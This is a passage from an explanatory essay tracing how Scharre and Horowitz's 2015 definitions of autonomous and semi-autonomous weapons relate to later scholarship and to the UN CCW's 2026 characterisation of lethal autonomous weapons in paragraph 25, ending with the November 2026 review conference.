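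Scharre and Horowitz classify the bomb as semi-autonomous because someone must know about the particular group of vehicles before launching it. Its flight is extremely short and it cannot search an area several kilometres across, so dropping it where there might be tanks would waste it. CNAS (2021), the think tank that published the paper, wrote of similar two-stage munitions that each submunition "selects and engages" a target in the group without human intervention. That is almost word for word the common-sense definition of an autonomous weapon. The bomb stays out of the autonomous class only because the 2015 definitions depend on whether a human chose the group.

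If a pilot sees eight tanks at a crossroads and attacks them, they are a specific group, because the pilot can say which vehicles they are. "All enemy tanks in this province" is a class, because the weapon discovers its members by searching. "The armoured brigade in that valley" falls between the two, because the attacking commander knows that the brigade is there but not where each vehicle is, or whether some have left. If a ninth tank reaches the crossroads while the pilot's bomb is falling, one of the bomb's submunitions may well hit it, although nobody counted it in the group.

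A definition could require people to fix the membership of a group before launch, but the sensor fuzed weapon itself might fail a strict version of that rule. Its attack stays close to the pilot's decision because it covers a small area for a short time. A definition could set numerical limits on area and time, but the paper's does not. Without them, a user could describe a wide search as an attack on one large group, and the definition would give a critic little basis for objecting.

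### Selection as a process

Sari questions the assumption, common to all these definitions, that either a person or a machine selects a target in a single act. NATO's procedure for planned attacks narrows the pool of possible targets at each of several stages. Political leaders first approve the kinds of target the force may consider. Staff then find candidates, gather intelligence on them, check its quality and confirm that each candidate is lawful to attack. Commanders rank and approve the targets, and the attacking unit must positively identify the target just before it fires.

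Even a weapon like the Harpy performs only the last part of target selection. People have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library of signals and set how close a match must be. Sari concludes that target selection is never fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon, and that the useful question is which parts people do before activation and which they leave to the machine.

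He nevertheless draws the boundary where Scharre and Horowitz draw it, at the choice of the specific target, and he has a legal reason. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

- gathering information about the target
- assessing how reliable the information is
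- deciding the target's legal status
- "individuation", which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other three steps were about

The last of the four steps matters most. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not tell anyone whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van, an example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari's shorter version of the article. A person who chooses the target can complete all four steps before launch, but if the weapon searches for members of a category, only the weapon can complete the fourth, because at launch there is no particular object to confirm.

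This gives the paper's distinction a basis that does not depend on what existed in 2015. The Red Cross reads the law differently and holds that people must make the legal assessments themselves, at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari objects that nobody can assess a target that has not yet been found.

His account does not fully answer Gubrud either. A missile that locks on after launch also has to find the right object, and may be unable to tell the chosen ship from a similar one nearby. Sari treats this as recognising a target that someone has already chosen, rather than choosing among alternatives. That distinction is sound as long as the crew has made sure there are no alternatives in view.

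### Recent weapons

The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, shows how little may separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Sari, drawing on the manufacturer's statements, writes that its automatic target recognition software learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then compares this with the camera image near the target area. In standard use, the pilot chooses a target type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. That makes the SPICE-250 semi-autonomous by the paper's definitions, however advanced its recognition software is.

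Rafael let users' policies and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another, and said the company might later add automatic selection of a second target. A bomb that chose its own second target would be autonomous, or human-supervised if someone could watch it and call it off. Sari also imagines a weapon of this kind searching an area for air defences and artillery in unknown positions. That weapon would plainly be autonomous, though it might use the same camera and software.

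The same test applies to a drone that loses its radio link near the end of an attack and steers itself by machine vision. If the pilot had already marked a particular vehicle, the drone is semi-autonomous, even though nobody can now stop it. If its software responds to the lost link by looking for any military vehicle, it is autonomous.

Reports of combat often omit whether the operators chose the specific targets. Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions reportedly attacked retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, and a UN panel of experts credited them with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. That capability would be enough to make the Kargu-2 autonomous under the directive, which covers weapons that "can" select and engage targets on their own. The paper's definition uses "intended to" instead, so applying it also requires knowing whether the operators had picked out the people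 or vehicles attacked.

### Munitions, platforms and operational systems

In his 2016 essay, Horowitz kept a version of the paper's definition but divided autonomous weapons by scale into munitions, platforms and operational systems. He classed the Harpy as a munition and compared it with the AMRAAM, a semi-autonomous air-to-air missile. Platforms are ships, aircraft or vehicles that choose targets and fire munitions at them. Few existed apart from the automatic guns that defend ships and bases. An operational system would plan a battle, or even decide whether to fight one, and direct people and robots to carry out the plan. He knew of no such system, even in development.

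Horowitz thought the ethical problems grow with each level. Someone still launches a munition and answers for doing so, and he saw no significant ethical difference between an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous one and "arguably even a bullet". He added in a note that, depending on the definition, autonomous munitions may not be lethal autonomous weapon systems. These views are hard to reconcile with the 2015 paper. There, he and Scharre called launching an autonomous weapon "a very different decision" from firing a homing missile, and they expected the first autonomous weapons to be loitering munitions.

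The operational level does not fit the earlier definitions well either. Horowitz imagines a machine that designs a battle plan while people select and engage the targets. Under the 2015 definitions, those people are in the loop and their weapons are not autonomous, yet he put the machine in the category that worried him most.

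## How much did the paper shape the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons?

Scharre and Horowitz took their taxonomy to the UN themselves. On 13 April 2015, two months after they published the paper, Scharre addressed the second CCW meeting of experts in Geneva, and CNAS issued a short primer for delegates the same month. In September 2026 states agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that looks much like the paper's. It is hard to tell whether the paper caused the resemblance, because Scharre and Horowitz had borrowed much of their wording from others.

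### What delegates heard and read in 2015

Scharre's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CNAS, 2015) begins with the taxonomy's three dimensions of autonomy. He called one of them, the task being performed, "undoubtedly the most important one" and narrowed the discussion to the decision to attack specific targets. He defined human "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" only in general terms, yet counted fire-and-forget missiles as under human control.

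Scharre expected the first autonomous weapons to be loitering missiles, adaptive cyber weapons or undersea vehicles that hunt submarines, since a machine has less need to tell soldiers from civilians where there are few civilians. Armed forces might want such weapons for their speed, for use where an enemy jams communications, or out of fear that rivals would build them first. Much of the address had little to do with definitions. He asked delegates to keep legal objections separate from moral and strategic ones. He also warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, in which autonomous weapons would react to one another too fast for people to step in.

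Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, reprinted the three definitions from the February paper and referred delegates to it for more. They also defined LAWS, a CCW term that states had yet to define, as weapon systems "intended to select and engage targets on their own". They told delegates that "over 30 nations already operate" supervised autonomous weapons, stating this more firmly than the February paper did in its most careful wording.

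The primer's only specific proposal was to examine strategic stability more closely, perhaps in a working group. States held a third informal meeting in 2016 and then set up a general Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

### Starting from human control instead

A rival approach first defines the control that people must have over any attack, then considers which weapons would fail that requirement. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The group set three conditions. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area and why an object was proposed as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information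 and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote their companion paper in March 2015, between the taxonomy and the Geneva meeting. They proposed three components of their own:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful
- designers build and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, so that people can control it effectively

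Scharre and Horowitz's example of a person without meaningful control is someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target.

This test sorts cases differently from the categories of the February paper. The button-presser fails the test but is in the loop in the general sense, because the machine does not act until the button is pressed. An air defence system in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon by the paper's definitions, yet Horowitz and Scharre consider it under meaningful control, because people set its rules, switch it on and watch it. The control approach therefore covers cases that the loop labels miss, such as the Patriot crew's shot at the Tornado in 2003.

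Horowitz and Scharre warned that, without a definition, the phrase "meaningful human control" merely moves the argument to "what is meaningful?" They also described a disagreement about its legal status, but took neither side. Some people see human control as a way to comply with the existing laws of war, while others want a new rule that could forbid a weapon even if it complied with those laws. Horowitz and Scharre derived their standard from weapons already in use, and nearly all the weapons they describe meet it. Armed forces can easily accept such a standard, but it offers little to anyone who thinks present practice is too loose.

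The GGE ended up using both approaches. In September 2025 delegates were debating both the characterisation of LAWS and the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The final text describes the weapons in one paragraph and covers human judgement and control in others.

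### SIPRI's credit to Scharre

The clearest acknowledgement of the three-part account is in SIPRI's full study of November 2017, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) divide approaches to autonomy along the same three dimensions and credit Scharre with the division, but their footnote cites his chapter in a 2015 NATO book, not the CNAS paper.

Scharre's account could reach the negotiators through Boulanin and Verbruggen's study. They wrote it for diplomats and campaigners, with money from the German, Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries, and ended with recommendations for the new GGE. They adopted the "functional" approach, which looks at each task separately, as Scharre had urged in Geneva. But they cite a 2014 study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, for this idea, so it was already circulating at the UN before Scharre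 and Horowitz's paper appeared.

The paper's definitions are also missing from the study's survey of existing ones, which covers the United States, Human Rights Watch, Britain, the Red Cross, Switzerland and the Holy See. Governments were still far apart on the definition. Britain's, for example, required a machine capable of understanding "a higher-level of intent and direction", which the Harpy is not, because it simply looks for radar signals. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised the GGE to stop treating autonomous weapons as a general category and to discuss how autonomy changes human control.

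### How states arrived at paragraph 25

Delegates kept working on the category anyway. In 2023, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), CCW members instructed the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, did this through a "rolling text" that he revised during and between sessions.

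The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target". The group had reached only provisional consensus on this wording. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, with the description of LAWS in paragraph 25.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the Exeter lawyer Aurel Sari examined the opening sentence, which covers one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The engagement must result in loss of life and happen "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

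Delegates were still changing that opening sentence in the last week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript of the debate on 31 August, records South Korea asking for the sentence to mention lethality. Ireland objected and New Zealand was wary. Panama argued that "lethal" has no legal basis in the laws of war, which also protect civilian objects and protect civilians from injury. Delegates added a mention of loss of life. The United States suggested the change from "a human" to "a human being".

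A harder argument concerned subparagraph (a), which excludes some weapons whose targets people have chosen. The chair, In den Bosch, proposed the phrase "specific group of targets". The Red Cross, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate said the chair's word order might let a machine pick individual targets from a broader category, while the alternative made clear that a human had chosen each one. South Korea and Spain thought the extra "specific" added little or nothing.

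Ireland called the exclusion a loophole regardless of its word order. Its delegate said the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and several states supported the idea. The paper's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same gap.

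### Paragraph 25 beside the 2015 definitions

Shortly before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch read out the understandings behind the paragraph. He said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if people specify only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it.

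Scharre and Horowitz made the same distinction between a bomb dropped on a known column of tanks and a Harpy sent to look for radars, but the two texts differ on intention.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Scharre and Horowitz (2015) | Paragraph 25 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the weapon | It "can" select and engage targets. | It "is intended to" select and engage targets. | It "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. |
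| Human choice that takes an attack outside the autonomous class | An operator has selected the individual targets or specific groups. | A person has decided on the individual targets or specific groups. | The people responsible for the attack have determined the specific target or group. |
| Must it be lethal? | No | No | Yes |

In den Bosch said that the characterisation does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to make it do so. The United Nations transcript of his statement is also machine-generated, so individual words may be wrong, but the passage is consistent with the adopted wording and with Ireland's objection on 31 August to a test based on design. Sari also reads the paragraph as basing the test on capability.

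Under the paper's definitions, the class of the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile depends on its mission. Paragraph 25 seems to cover the missile if it can find and sink a ship that nobody picked. The paragraph's exclusion might still exempt it on a mission against a chosen ship, because the exclusion concerns what people have determined, not what the machine can do. In den Bosch told delegates to read the two sentences of the subparagraph together, which leaves the status of a weapon capable of both kinds of attack uncertain.

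In den Bosch said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A weapon that can kill would therefore be covered even when a particular attack destroys only equipment, a point New Zealand had wanted the group to make clear.

Paragraph 25 may also cover more equipment than the paper does. Horowitz and Scharre counted sensors and communications links as parts of a weapon system if they were "necessary for an engagement to occur". The GGE's earlier phrase, "functionally integrated", set a similar limit. In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase, "operating together", meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. He gives the example of a military weather station, which may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. In a network where any of several sensors might feed any of several weapons, he argues, nobody could list the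 parts of the autonomous weapon in advance, and states might have to put ordinary sensors through legal review as weapons.

### Influence or common ancestry?

The similarity between paragraph 25 and the paper is weak evidence of influence, because the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross had all published similar terms before 2015. Stronger evidence would be a match on a point where the paper differed from those earlier terms.

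The paper does not appear to have shaped the talks, since older texts are enough to account for the wording states chose. Its main innovation was to define autonomous weapons by intention, but states defined them by capability, as the Pentagon's 2012 directive had. The states' phrase "without intervention by a human being" is close to the directive's "without further intervention by a human operator". Their exclusion for specific groups also matches the directive, which was the paper's source for the same exclusion. The word "identify" may come partly from the Red Cross, which by 2015 included identifying targets in its account of the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking.

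The case for influence is stronger for the three dimensions, since SIPRI credited Scharre with them. But a speaker at the Red Cross meeting of March 2014 had already proposed the same three, and Scharre spoke to CCW delegates that May, so the delegates had learned some things from him before the paper came out.

Diplomats can absorb a paper's ideas without copying its words, and a consensus text is unlikely to credit its sources. The directive lists homing missiles as semi-autonomous, whereas Scharre and Horowitz explained at length why a missile fired at a known ship differs from one sent to search for ships. In den Bosch had to explain the same distinction in 2026. The paper probably helped make it familiar, and the primer put it directly before delegates. The evidence supports only this modest influence. Scharre may well have contributed more to paragraph 25 through the directive, whose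 drafting he led three years before the paper.

### The review conference of November 2026

States agreed on the description but not on a treaty. On the day the GGE finished, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that resistance from the United States and Russia might prevent any result. In the end, neither country blocked the group's report. The next decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November.

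States that wanted a treaty outnumbered those that opposed one. In September 2025, 42 countries had declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported a binding instrument.

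Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Russia and the United States wanted more freedom to develop autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to open formal negotiations to Russia. Turkey had joined the consensus in September on condition that the elements create no new obligations. Its delegate said then that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

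Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference compromised and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, according to its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement left open whether the result would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

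By then the main blocs disagreed much more about whether to accept binding rules than about what an autonomous weapon is. Scharre and Horowitz had warned in 2015 that unclear terms would spoil the debate, but states that shared a working description still could not agree to negotiate. The description was also easy to accept while no rules depended on it. In den Bosch called it a working characterisation, and Turkey accepted it as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings. Thöni expects a decision in the next two years on which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates. States will then have practical reasons to argue about how large a "specific group" can be, and Sari expects the questions left unresolved in paragraph 25 to return.
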